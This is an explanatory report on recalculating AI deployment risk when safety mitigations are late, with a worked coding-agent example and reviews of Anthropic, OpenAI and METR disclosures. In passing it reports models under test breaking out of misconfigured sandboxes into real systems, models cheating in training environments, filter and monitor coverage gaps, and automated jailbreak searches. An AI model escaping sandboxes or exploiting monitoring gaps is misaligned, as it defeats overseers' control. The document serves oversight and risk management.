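# Reassessing deployment risk when planned AI safety mitigations are delayed

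## What a delayed mitigation is and why it changes the risk of a system in service

AI developers often release a system before all of its safeguards are ready. The people who approve the release usually know this, and judge the system safe enough on the understanding that a particular filter, monitor or patch will arrive by a particular date. If it is late, the system keeps running without a safeguard that the approval depended on.

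Suppose a company releases a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write code and run commands on customers' computers. The agent can delete files, install software and read passwords. This worries the company's risk assessors, but the engineers have promised to add an action monitor within a month, which will check each command before the agent runs it and stop the dangerous ones. The assessors decide that one month without the monitor is tolerable because the agent will have few customers at first. Then the engineers run into trouble and don't finish the monitor until the end of month four. By that time the agent has many times more customers, and the company has upgraded its underlying model. Each week someone reports that the monitor is nearly done, and nobody ever decides to accept four months without it.

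### The terms

A mitigation is a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sorted common mitigations into five types: limits on what a model knows, training that shapes its behaviour, systems that detect and block bad use, controls on who can use the model and what the model can access, and help for outside defenders. Security controls and patches also count, though the Forum left organisational security off its list. Insurance and decisions to accept a risk do not count, because neither reduces harm (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

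A planned mitigation is one that a developer has said it will add by some date but that does not yet fully work, so a partly working monitor still counts as planned. OpenAI has a monitor watching the coding agents that its own staff use, but according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, real-time blocking was still planned. Anyone relying on the monitor to stop a bad command, rather than find it later, was relying on a mitigation that was not yet in place.

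A mitigation is essential if the developer's stated reason for accepting the risk no longer holds without it. Developers do not always know which mitigations are essential. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that models under test had broken into real computer systems after someone misconfigured a test environment. The company acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence.

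A developer can set out this argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals for safety cases that cover a deployment window, in which the developer must show that the chance of catastrophe stays below a threshold for a stated period. The coding agent's late monitor is a problem under such a safety case, because the evidence covered one month of unmonitored use and the agent has now run unmonitored for four months. The same researchers doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast, because a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may give false comfort. That seems right, but it applies mostly to hazards nobody thought of, and the missing monitor is a documented one.

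The gap period starts on the date the risk judgement assumed a mitigation would work and ends on the date the mitigation is shown to work. For the coding agent, it lasts at least three months. This excludes the first month, because the assessors knowingly accepted the risk for that month. The gap period continues after the monitor is installed, until a test shows that it works.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the mitigations actually in place. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, urges companies to publish safety test results from before and after they apply mitigations, since most publish only one set. A developer whose mitigation is late needs both sets, because the safety of the system in service falls somewhere between them.

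Finally, an interim measure is a temporary restriction or control that stands in for a missing mitigation. For the coding agent, the company might require a person to approve every command. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, included a general duty to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if Anthropic could not install required safeguards at once.

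### Four conditions that look alike

"The safeguard isn't fully there yet" can describe several situations. They begin at different times and leave different people exposed, so it helps to find out which one applies before doing anything else.

A developer may never have put the mitigation in place. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that the company's own framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The model did have other protections. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes training it to refuse clearly malicious requests and using monitors to send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. So the dispute was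 mostly about what OpenAI had promised. Without a clear record of which mitigations a release depends on, outsiders (and probably insiders) can't tell whether a mitigation is missing or was never required.

A mitigation may also work well but cover only part of the traffic. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had that access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). For nearly all of this eleven-month gap period, Anthropic believed there was no gap in coverage. It did not consider the contractor platforms in its February 2026 risk report, and later corrected that report's rating from "very low"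 to "low".

The percentage of traffic a monitor misses can be a misleading measure of risk. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents misses less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in bespoke or local setups, but the risk depends on what people do in those setups. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic's internal monitors cover only a sample of some kinds of agent traffic. Sampling can detect a behavior that recurs over thousands of sessions, but it will probably miss a single disastrous command.

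A mitigation that once worked can also weaken without anything breaking. Anthropic vets the practice environments in which it trains models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), because a model that can cheat in them may learn to cheat elsewhere. By spring 2026 the company was building environments faster than its vetting system could check them. It froze changes for roughly a month, rebuilt the process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use. Software updates can have a similar effect. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, generally need retraining for each new model version, so a routine upgrade can degrade a monitor that depends on one without anyone noticing. When a mitigation weakens gradually, it is hard to date the start of the gap period.

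The remaining condition is a known flaw whose patch is late. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain a model under test. Models had exploited the mistakes but had not compromised anything outside the sandboxes. At the end of August the company was still working on repairs. It gave no date for them in its public account, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are late. Anthropic was more cautious with some of its training environments and kept them switched off until an updated classifier was ready. While an environment is off, a late fix delays work but adds no risk.

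A fast patch does not guarantee a short exposure. The Next Web also reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the flaw had been exploitable for several weeks.

### What changes while the mitigation is missing

A company's decision to accept a risk for one month does not cover four months. The coding agent runs without a monitor for four times as long as the assessors agreed to, and because its use is growing, the number of unchecked commands is more than four times what they accepted. Treating the delay as a scheduling matter hides this increase, because a schedule shows when the work will finish, not what the system does in the meantime.

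The company usually can't just scale up its estimate, because other things change during the delay. In April 2026 Anthropic's security team concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Anthropic's newest model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, staff were running autonomous agents on a scale that older monitoring could not handle, and the company kept adding infrastructure. This happened even though Anthropic had a large safety staff, and no single late project was to blame. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

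A model's capabilities can also change while a mitigation is delayed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave a safety margin below the level of risk they consider acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for capability gains after the assessment, for tests that missed some of what the model could do, and for mitigations that people circumvent or switch off. A developer with such a margin might get through a short delay without exceeding the level of risk it had accepted. However, Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave the margin out.

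Attackers also use the delay to improve their methods. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text crafted to get around its safeguards, had fallen somewhat, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. It also cited some evidence that breaking safeguards was getting cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. Anthropic warned in its May 2025 account of its biological and chemical safeguards that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically", and its current safety roadmap says the company cannot assure any specific level of protection against future attackers. A monitor designed in spring and delivered in autumn may therefore be weaker on arrival than the assessors assumed, even if the engineers built exactly what they promised.

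Delaying a monitor also makes it harder to tell whether the delay is doing harm, because the monitor would have produced the evidence. A company's statement that it has had no incidents is therefore weak evidence if its monitor is late. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so the company later had to search the raw transcripts. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but discovering the gap led Anthropic to think it more likely that others of the same kind existed. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, made a related complaint about the July disclosures. It said that the earliest incident dated from April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months, and that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

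Time can also lower the estimated risk. If other safeguards are in place and someone is reading the logs, several months without problems are a reason to reduce the estimate. But the company has to redo the estimate and record the new figure rather than assume the risk has fallen.

### Why systems stay in service anyway

Most developers in this position keep the system running, and often they have decent reasons.

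People quickly come to depend on a system. Customers of the coding agent may have built it into how they test and release their own software, and a sudden withdrawal would disrupt that work. Some would switch to another agent with weaker safeguards, or run an openly available model with no monitor. A fair comparison therefore includes the risks of withdrawal. These risks are a much stronger argument against shutting everything off overnight than against restricting the riskiest functions, because most customers would barely notice the restrictions.

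The argument from competition is more contentious. Anthropic now holds that some safety commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful developer that falls behind loses its influence on how the technology develops. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the company dropped its commitment to pause on these grounds and turned some demanding security measures into recommendations for the whole industry, without lowering any mitigation it already had. GovAI's initial reaction was rather negative. The argument has some force for measures that would set a company back by years. It is much weaker for the coding agent, where the alternative to carrying on is a few months of restricted use. Every developer can also make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none will slow down because a monitor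 is missing.

The missing mitigation may also be minor. Developers layer safeguards so that one can fail without disaster, which Bengio and colleagues call defence in depth. Some planned measures also turn out to add little. Anthropic (2026) ran an extra check over a sample of its training data, found that it caught nothing the existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A six-month delay to that check would probably have done no harm. But Anthropic learned this by running the check. A team that has not yet built its monitor can only guess how much it matters, and has an incentive to underestimate it.

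Developers sometimes delay a mitigation for safety reasons. Anthropic moved one security research goal on its public roadmap from May to September 2026 so that the people could do broader security work, which it thought would do more good. In other cases, a developer plans from the start to run a system before its checks are complete. A retired goal in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) let a senior officer approve temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit was finished. Staff then had to complete the audit and seek a second approval within "a reasonable period of time". The second approval is valuable because it forces someone to look again, but the deadline is weak because it doesn't specify a length of time.

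A developer cannot work out how much risk it is now running from any of these reasons, so the work has to start earlier. The developer records which mitigations a release depends on, notices when one is late, and recalculates the risk for the longer period without it. It then adds interim measures, decides whether the system should stay in service, sets a deadline for the missing mitigation, and notifies the people who need to know.

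## Recording which mitigations a deployment depends on, and noticing when one is late

The engineers at the coding agent's company kept the monitor's delivery date in their project tracker, and the risk assessors had a memo approving the release, but neither document referred to the other. When the date in the tracker slipped, the assessors had no reason to reopen the memo. As a result, the company went four months without a monitor, though nobody there had decided to accept that gap.

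A mitigation record has one entry for each mitigation that the release depends on. The company should write it before approving the release, because once customers rely on the system, people may start to remember a missing mitigation as optional.

### What an entry contains

Each entry starts with the risk that the mitigation lowers, described narrowly enough to test. "Unsafe behaviour" is too broad, but "the agent deletes a customer's files without permission" works because an engineer can try to make it happen. The entry then gives the size of the reduction and the basis for that figure. The figure will often be a guess, which is fine if it is marked as one, because whoever recalculates the risk later needs to know which numbers came from tests.

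Next the assessors decide whether the mitigation is essential. They can check quickly by crossing it out of the approval memo and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. The answer can change, so they should repeat the check whenever the company upgrades the model or opens the system to new kinds of customer.

The due date is the date by which the risk judgement assumed the mitigation would be working. The engineers' current forecast belongs in a separate field, which they can update whenever they learn something new. Only the people who accepted the risk can change the due date, and only by redoing the risk judgement. If a company uses one field for both, each new forecast overwrites the due date and the mitigation is never recorded as late. On the due date, the mitigation counts as late unless someone can show that it has passed a test.

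Each entry also names two people, one who delivers the mitigation and one who owns the risk. The person building a monitor knows the most about a delay, but also has the most reason to be optimistic about how long it will last. If the same person owned the risk, they would be deciding whether their own delay matters.

The hardest field to fill in is the observation that would show the mitigation is missing. People tend to record signs that a monitor works, such as alerts, but a week without alerts can mean either that the agent did nothing dangerous or that the monitor is off. The company needs a signal that appears even when the agent does nothing dangerous. It can send a harmless test command through every route on a schedule and raise an alarm if the monitor fails to stop it. It can also compare the number of commands the agent ran with the number the monitor checked.

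The company released the coding agent on June 1. Here are two entries for the agent as they might read on July 20, with invented figures.

| Field | Action monitor | Malware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Planned | In place |
| Risk it lowers | The agent deletes files or reads passwords on a customer's computer without permission | Customers use the agent to write malicious software |
| By how much | Stops about 9 in 10 dangerous commands (a guess, from a trial on 200 commands) | Stops about 19 in 20 malicious requests (outside testers, May) |
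| Blocks or only records | Blocks | Blocks |
| Where it runs | Nowhere yet | Website and programming interface, but not 12 staff test accounts |
| Essential | Yes, after the first month or above 500 customers | Yes |
| Due date | July 1 | June 1 (met) |
| Forecasts so far | July 1, July 22, August 12 | None |
| Delivers it | Head of agent engineering | Head of abuse prevention |
| Risk owner | Chief product officer | Chief product officer |
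| What would show it missing | A test command runs when the monitor should have stopped it, or the agent runs more commands than the monitor checks | A weekly test request gets an answer on any route, or a route shows no checks for a day |

The monitor's entry has a customer limit as well as a date because the assessors accepted the first month without it on the understanding that few people would use the agent. If the agent passed 500 customers in the second week, the monitor became late that week. The filter's entry lists an exemption for 12 accounts. An exemption this small may be reasonable, and recording the number lets someone notice if it grows.

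The row on blocking matters because a monitor that reads transcripts the next day can't undo a deleted database. In its appendix on internal monitoring, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) puts monitoring after the event under one heading, and sandboxes, reviews of code changes and blocking classifiers under another.

### Tying the record to the safety case

Someone still has to remember to read the record. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Cârlan, Gomez, Mathew and colleagues (2024) proposed a partly automatic way to prompt people to revisit the safety argument when the facts it relies on change. The method comes from work on self-driving cars, where engineers attach "safety performance indicators", which are measured quantities with thresholds, to the claims in a safety case. When an indicator crosses its threshold, software flags the claims that depend on it, and people revise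 them. The researchers tried the method on a template safety case about AI models that can help with cyberattacks.

For the coding agent, the main claim might be that the agent is unlikely to do serious damage on customers' computers. Two smaller claims support it: few customers use the agent before the monitor works, and the monitor works from July 1. The customer count is an indicator for the first, and the test command is an indicator for the second. If the test command runs unblocked on July 1, the software marks the main claim as unsupported, and the assessors find out that day. From a plain list, they would learn that the monitor is late but would have to work out which conclusions had depended on it.

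Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original argument still has to be right, especially where the possible harm is severe. An indicator can detect only a change that someone thought to measure. If the safety case leaves out a group of users, its indicators can all look normal while those users have no safeguards.

### What Anthropic's policy requires when practice departs from plan

Anthropic has put part of this into its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. When a report describes mitigations that are in place or that the company "plan[s] to implement shortly", Anthropic promises to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report.

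This puts a planned mitigation under the same rule as a working one, which most project trackers don't do. It also lets Anthropic comply by reporting that a mitigation is late instead of installing it. The policy also calls for a "strong attempt" to keep changes from significantly increasing the risk, but this applies to ongoing changes "as opposed to temporary" ones, and the policy doesn't define "temporary". If a team expected each month to have its monitor by the next, it could in good faith call a year-long delay temporary.

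If mitigation practices changed, even temporarily, Anthropic's next Risk Report must discuss how this affected the overall level of risk. The report must also address roadmap goals that Anthropic changed or missed, but the policy doesn't require it to discuss how these affected risk.

Reporting can be slow. A Risk Report covers events up to a date no more than 30 days before publication, so the report of August 14 stopped at July 15. If a mitigation failed on July 16, Anthropic could wait until mid-February 2027 to disclose it, which is seven months. The policy does call for extra analyses between reports, but only new or newly assessed models trigger them. A lost safeguard on an existing model does not. (The European Union's code of practice has its own rule on when a developer must update its Model Report.)

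News of a delay should spread faster inside the company. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like, and the board hears about these reports every quarter. Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose role is close to that of a risk owner. The officer approves deployment decisions and, with the chief executive, makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but a company could follow all of them while a monitor was still missing.

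OpenAI and Google DeepMind focus more on the decision to release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for any model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area. These safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the model is deployed, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case once a model reaches a critical capability level. A governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release, and the company can update it afterwards.

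On paper these rules are stricter than Anthropic's, since a promise of future safeguards should not get a dangerous model through the review. They help less when a safeguard stops working after release, or when a team has promised one that the framework didn't require. Delays at these companies are also harder for outsiders to see. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's August disclosures about its own safeguards. Anthropic's long list of published problems is therefore poor evidence that it has more problems than other developers.

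### The Frontier Safety Roadmap as a record of delay

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of dated safety goals, with a log of changes and an archive of earlier wordings. The company calls these public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will grade itself on them openly. It also promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because the company failed to meet it. The log now covers eight months, long enough to check whether an outsider could follow a delay and work out how it affected the risk.

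| Goal | Target | Outcome | Stated effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for a high-security research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then broadly achieved | Expected the switch in priorities to benefit safety, without an amount |
| Prototype for verifying model outputs | September 30, 2026 | Delivered | None |
| Study of data retention | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29, with no follow-up goal | None |
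| Policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Complete, in a log entry of July 8 | None |
| Alignment checks | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired on October 19 | None for the part that fell short |
| Automated search for weaknesses in filters | January 1, 2027 | Finished on October 6, 2026 | None |

The security project is the clearest delay. Anthropic wanted to know what its work would look like under extreme security, including networks isolated from the outside world. On April 2 it gave itself until May 15 to list the components it would need and make a first estimate of costs and timelines. On May 5 it moved the deadline to September 30 because it wanted the staff to work on a broader programme of security improvements. Early discussions had also led it to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

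This is a pretty good notice of delay. It came ten days before the deadline, gave a reason and identified the work that would benefit. Anthropic didn't estimate how much risk the extra 138 days added, but the omission does little harm here because the overdue item was a study, and no running system lost a safeguard. The delay could still push back any safeguards the study leads to, and the log has no estimate of that either.

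By October Anthropic had the list of controls and had started putting them into production. It had also built prototype environments to measure how much the extra security would reduce productivity, which went beyond the study it had promised. It had not focused on matching physical security controls, although these were part of the project's original description. The companion project, a check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of model weights, was running on production systems. During this work Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault.

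The log also records that in July Anthropic corrected the project's deadline in the main text from September 15 to September 30, the date already in the log. A reader relying on the earlier date would have counted the project as late two weeks before it was due.

The retired alignment goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had kept its constitution, the document describing how its models should behave, public and up to date, and it now tests every model it assesses against that document. But it had also planned to red-team its alignment arguments thoroughly, meaning that people would try to break its case that the models are safe. One method was to train models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether the usual tests caught them. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would meet the goal overall. In October it reported doing this red-teaming "though not as extensively as we had intended".

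A sentence about risk would have helped most in this entry. Anthropic uses its alignment assessments to argue that the risk from misaligned models is low, and less testing of those assessments means less reason to trust the argument. The difference may be small, but the entry doesn't discuss it. The phrase "retiring this goal in its current form" also makes it hard to tell how much of the shortfall Anthropic still intends to make up.

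Finishing early raises the same question. Anthropic planned to build an automated method for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and to beat the outsiders who earn rewards for reporting them. It compared the two on eight questions across three generations of its biological-weapons filters. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, taking one or two days rather than weeks or months. This lowers the risk only to the extent that Anthropic fixes the weaknesses the system finds, and the entry has no figures on fixes.

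The study of data retention also met its deadline, with three days to spare. It examined how Anthropic could keep some customers' data private and still detect misuse. Anthropic had promised to either publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it would not, and it did the latter. It began a major project on the subject but set no public date for it, explaining that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. They may well do so, but without a public date, nobody outside the company can tell whether the work is late.

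Anthropic could fix most of this by adding one line to each entry to state which risk the change affects, whether its estimate of that risk has changed, and why.

### Eleven months without a filter

A log of goals helps only if someone notices when a mitigation is late. For most of the eleven months to April 2026, nobody at Anthropic knew that its biological-weapons filters were off on the contractor platforms.

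The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. According to The Next Web, it switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw what the filters found. Without alerts, the failure looked the same as an absence of dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) appeared about nine months into the gap. It listed real-time filters and "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections for the strongest models. The contractors in effect had such an exemption, but outside vendors had vetted them instead of Anthropic, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even a low-level malicious actor. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example in red-teaming.

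The February description was therefore already wrong when it was published, so a rule about later deviations could not have helped. A field for where each filter runs might have helped, because someone would have had to list the routes, and the contractor platforms would have either been listed or been noticeably missing.

Anthropic discovered the problem after publishing that report, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). The Next Web doesn't explain what led to the discovery. Anthropic received an outside tip in April, but it concerned the separate incident in which a few contractors obtained an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological filters blocking its answers.

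To judge the consequences, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

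That conclusion is plausible, but the review is weakest where Anthropic had identified a danger, because a malicious contractor in a red-teaming job would produce transcripts that look like red-teaming. The flagged transcripts included 378 of these. If the 30 were a random sample from that group, and five of the 378 were real attempts at misuse, the sample would miss all five about two times in three. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with screening 133 million exchanges.

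The deviation rule worked in one respect. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its next Risk Report, discussed its effect on the risk and corrected the February rating. But the public did not learn of the failure until four months after the filters came on.

### Whether the monitoring would notice

Anthropic has a mixed record of finding safeguard failures without outside prompting. It learned of the contractors' access key from outsiders, and it searched for break-ins by models being tested only after OpenAI's disclosure. Rep. Casar's office saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught those break-ins.

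*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post, makes the same point. Anthropic argues that risk is low partly because its automated monitoring would detect models badly misbehaving. By thezvi's count, models under test had unintended internet access 141,006 times, with three break-ins at real websites, before a retrospective review found it. Still, thezvi is glad that Anthropic publishes these reports, and had expected a company to have problems at least this bad but not to disclose them all.

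An internal check turned up another weak mitigation. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review the draft section on misalignment. The Next Web reports that the model found the section largely faithful but in one place "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic accepted the criticism. Readers shouldn't rely too heavily on a Claude model's review of claims about Claude models, but the exercise suggests an easy test for any mitigation record, which is to give a reviewer both the record and the internal messages and ask where they disagree.

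METR, an outside research group that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the same part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had the rating right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

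If METR is right, monitoring may not yet be an essential mitigation for this particular risk, because the models can't do enough damage for the conclusion to depend on it. That will change as the models improve, even if the monitor and its due date stay the same. A six-month delay that didn't matter with one model could matter with the next, which is a strong reason to review the "essential" field with every new model.

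Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to rud.is's reading of the August report. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations, roughly the kind of mistake behind the contractor gap. By January 1, 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical development work, with AI checking them for signs of trouble.

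### Warning signs

The first check is whether a mitigation covers as much as the company has stated. Suppose an agent runs 100 million commands, and 10 million of them go through a route that the monitor can't see. If the company calculates coverage from the monitor's own logs, those 10 million are missing from both the commands checked and the total, so it reports 100% coverage when the true figure is 90%. The total has to come from another source, such as billing records or the servers that run the model.

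A monitor that covers everything can still fall behind, because people have to read what it flags. If it raises 400 alerts a week and staff can read 300, then after ten weeks there are 1,000 unread alerts. Staff who read the oldest first will take more than three weeks to reach one that arrives today. At that point the monitor gives little protection against anything fast, although it would still pass every technical test. Anthropic had a similar problem when it built training environments faster than it could vet them. It's also worth checking why a backlog shrank, because hiring more readers keeps the protection the company promised, while raising the score at which the monitor sends an alert does not.

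Repeated postponements are easy to spot if the record keeps old forecasts. The action monitor's forecast completion date moved from July 1 to July 22 and then to August 12. If the engineers made each new forecast when the previous date arrived, their estimate of the remaining time stayed at three weeks. One postponement with a good reason, like that of Anthropic's security project, means little. Two or three of similar length suggest that the team doesn't know what is left to do, and the risk owner should stop using its forecast. Deferring a repair to a later software release is a variant that can look orderly on paper, as it did when Boeing deferred the repair of a cockpit alert.

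The wording of a goal can also change. Anthropic first committed to updating its public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July 2026 it revised this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text, so the 90 days now start later. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new trigger is arguably more sensible, since an internal draft affects nobody until a model is trained on it. But an update that would have been overdue under the old wording might not be under the new one.

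Changing a capability threshold can also move the due date for more serious safeguards. Anthropic plans to extend its protections once its models pass a threshold for help with novel biological weapons. In May 2026 it revised that threshold, saying the change would better track the threat it was worried about. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic judges its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

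After its October update, the roadmap still tied the extra protections to the point where models could "significantly help" such attackers. The protections may already be due under that wording, although they are not due under the policy's. thezvi considers the new threshold a reasonable description of the main scenario, but says that it leaves out other ways a model could help and that it should be much harder for companies to loosen a rule when an event is about to trigger it. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by copying the trigger's exact wording into the mitigation record on the day it makes the promise. Any later edit then counts as a change to the due date, which the risk owner has to approve.

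## Recalculating the risk for the time the mitigation is missing

On July 1 the coding agent runs a test command that the monitor should have stopped, and the assessors learn that the monitor is late. They had accepted the risk of running the agent without it in June. To calculate how much risk the delay adds, they need the rates of serious harm with and without the monitor, and the length of the gap.

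### The formula

*Added risk = (harm rate without the mitigation − harm rate with it) × length of the gap*

The agent would do some harm even with the monitor running, and the company accepted that harm when it approved the release. The delay adds only the difference between the rate of harm without the monitor and the rate with it.

Suppose the agent runs a million commands in June (all the figures for the agent are invented). The assessors read a sample of the logs and estimate that 1 command in 100,000 is dangerous, or ten a month. They guess that 1 in 500 of those does serious harm, such as wiping a customer's only copy of a database. Without the monitor, that gives 0.02 serious incidents a month, or about one every four years. The monitor stopped 9 in 10 dangerous commands in its trial, but the assessors estimate that it would prevent only 8 in 10 serious incidents, because some damage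 comes from a series of commands that look harmless one at a time. With the monitor, the rate would therefore be 0.004 a month.

Each month without the monitor adds 0.016 expected incidents, so four months add 0.064. An expected count this small is close to the probability of at least one incident, which here is roughly 1 in 16. The gap period, which excludes June, accounts for 0.048 of this total.

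That assumes constant use. If use grows, the assessors have to calculate each month separately and add up the results. The table assumes growth of 20% a month. Its last two columns also assume an interim measure that halves the unmonitored rate by requiring a person to approve the riskiest commands from July 1.

| Month | Use (June = 1) | Added risk | Running total | Added risk with approvals | Running total with approvals |
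|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1.00 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| July | 1.20 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| August | 1.44 | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.032 |
| September | 1.73 | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.010 | 0.042 |

Growth of 20% a month, which is modest for a new product, raises the four-month total from 0.064 to 0.086. If use doubled every month, the total would be 0.24. The company also upgraded the agent's model during the delay, so the assessors should re-estimate both rates from the month of the upgrade.

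The approvals cut the total to 0.042. Halving the unmonitored rate reduces the added risk by more than half, because the 0.004 that would remain even with a monitor is subtracted both before and after the halving. At June's level of use, the added risk falls from 0.016 a month to 0.006. If the company took until August 1 to introduce the approvals, the total would be 0.054.

A risk budget is the most additional risk a developer decides in advance to accept during a gap period. Suppose the company had set a budget of 0.03. June uses 0.016 of it, leaving 0.014. Without the approvals, the remainder runs out around July 22 (day 52). With them, it lasts until late August (about day 84). The monitor arrives at the end of September, so the company exceeds the budget either way unless it restricts the agent further.

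### Why the planned finish date is the wrong input

On July 1 the engineers forecast that they will finish on July 22. Three weeks at July's level of use adds 0.013, which brings the total since June to 0.029. That is just inside the budget, so the assessors could conclude that they need to do nothing.

A planned finish date is usually when the work will end if nothing else goes wrong, so the assessors should ask for several possible dates and the probability of each. Suppose the engineers give a 50% chance of finishing in two months, 30% in four and 20% in eight. The mean gap is 3.8 months (0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 8), even though the most likely gap is two months.

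When use is growing, even the mean gap understates the added risk, because the later months have the most traffic. The mean gap of 3.8 months from July 1 adds 0.096. It's better to calculate the added risk for each possible finish date and then average. Two months add 0.042, four add 0.103 and eight add 0.317, for a weighted average of 0.115. That is more than eight times the figure from the July 22 forecast. Over half of it comes from the eight-month case, which has only a 1 in 5 chance and which a project plan would leave out.

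The spread also shows how a missed date changes the expected delay. If two months pass and the monitor still isn't finished, the two-month case is ruled out, and the chances become 60% for four months in total and 40% for eight. The expected remaining time is then 3.6 months, nearly as long as at the start. It barely falls because the missed date is evidence that the work is harder than expected, which teams overlook when they assume, as they tend to, that they must be closer to the end.

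These percentages are guesses too, but a company can check them against its own records. If its last ten safeguards took, on average, twice as long as first forecast, that average is a better starting point than the engineers' confidence.

### How nuclear plants do the calculation

Nuclear plants have duplicates of most of their safety equipment, and they sometimes have to run with one item out of service. A plant's operating rules set a "completion time", the longest this may last before the plant has to shut down or take some other action. Since the mid-1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has let plants use risk calculations to argue for longer completion times. It describes the method in Regulatory Guide 1.177, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011).

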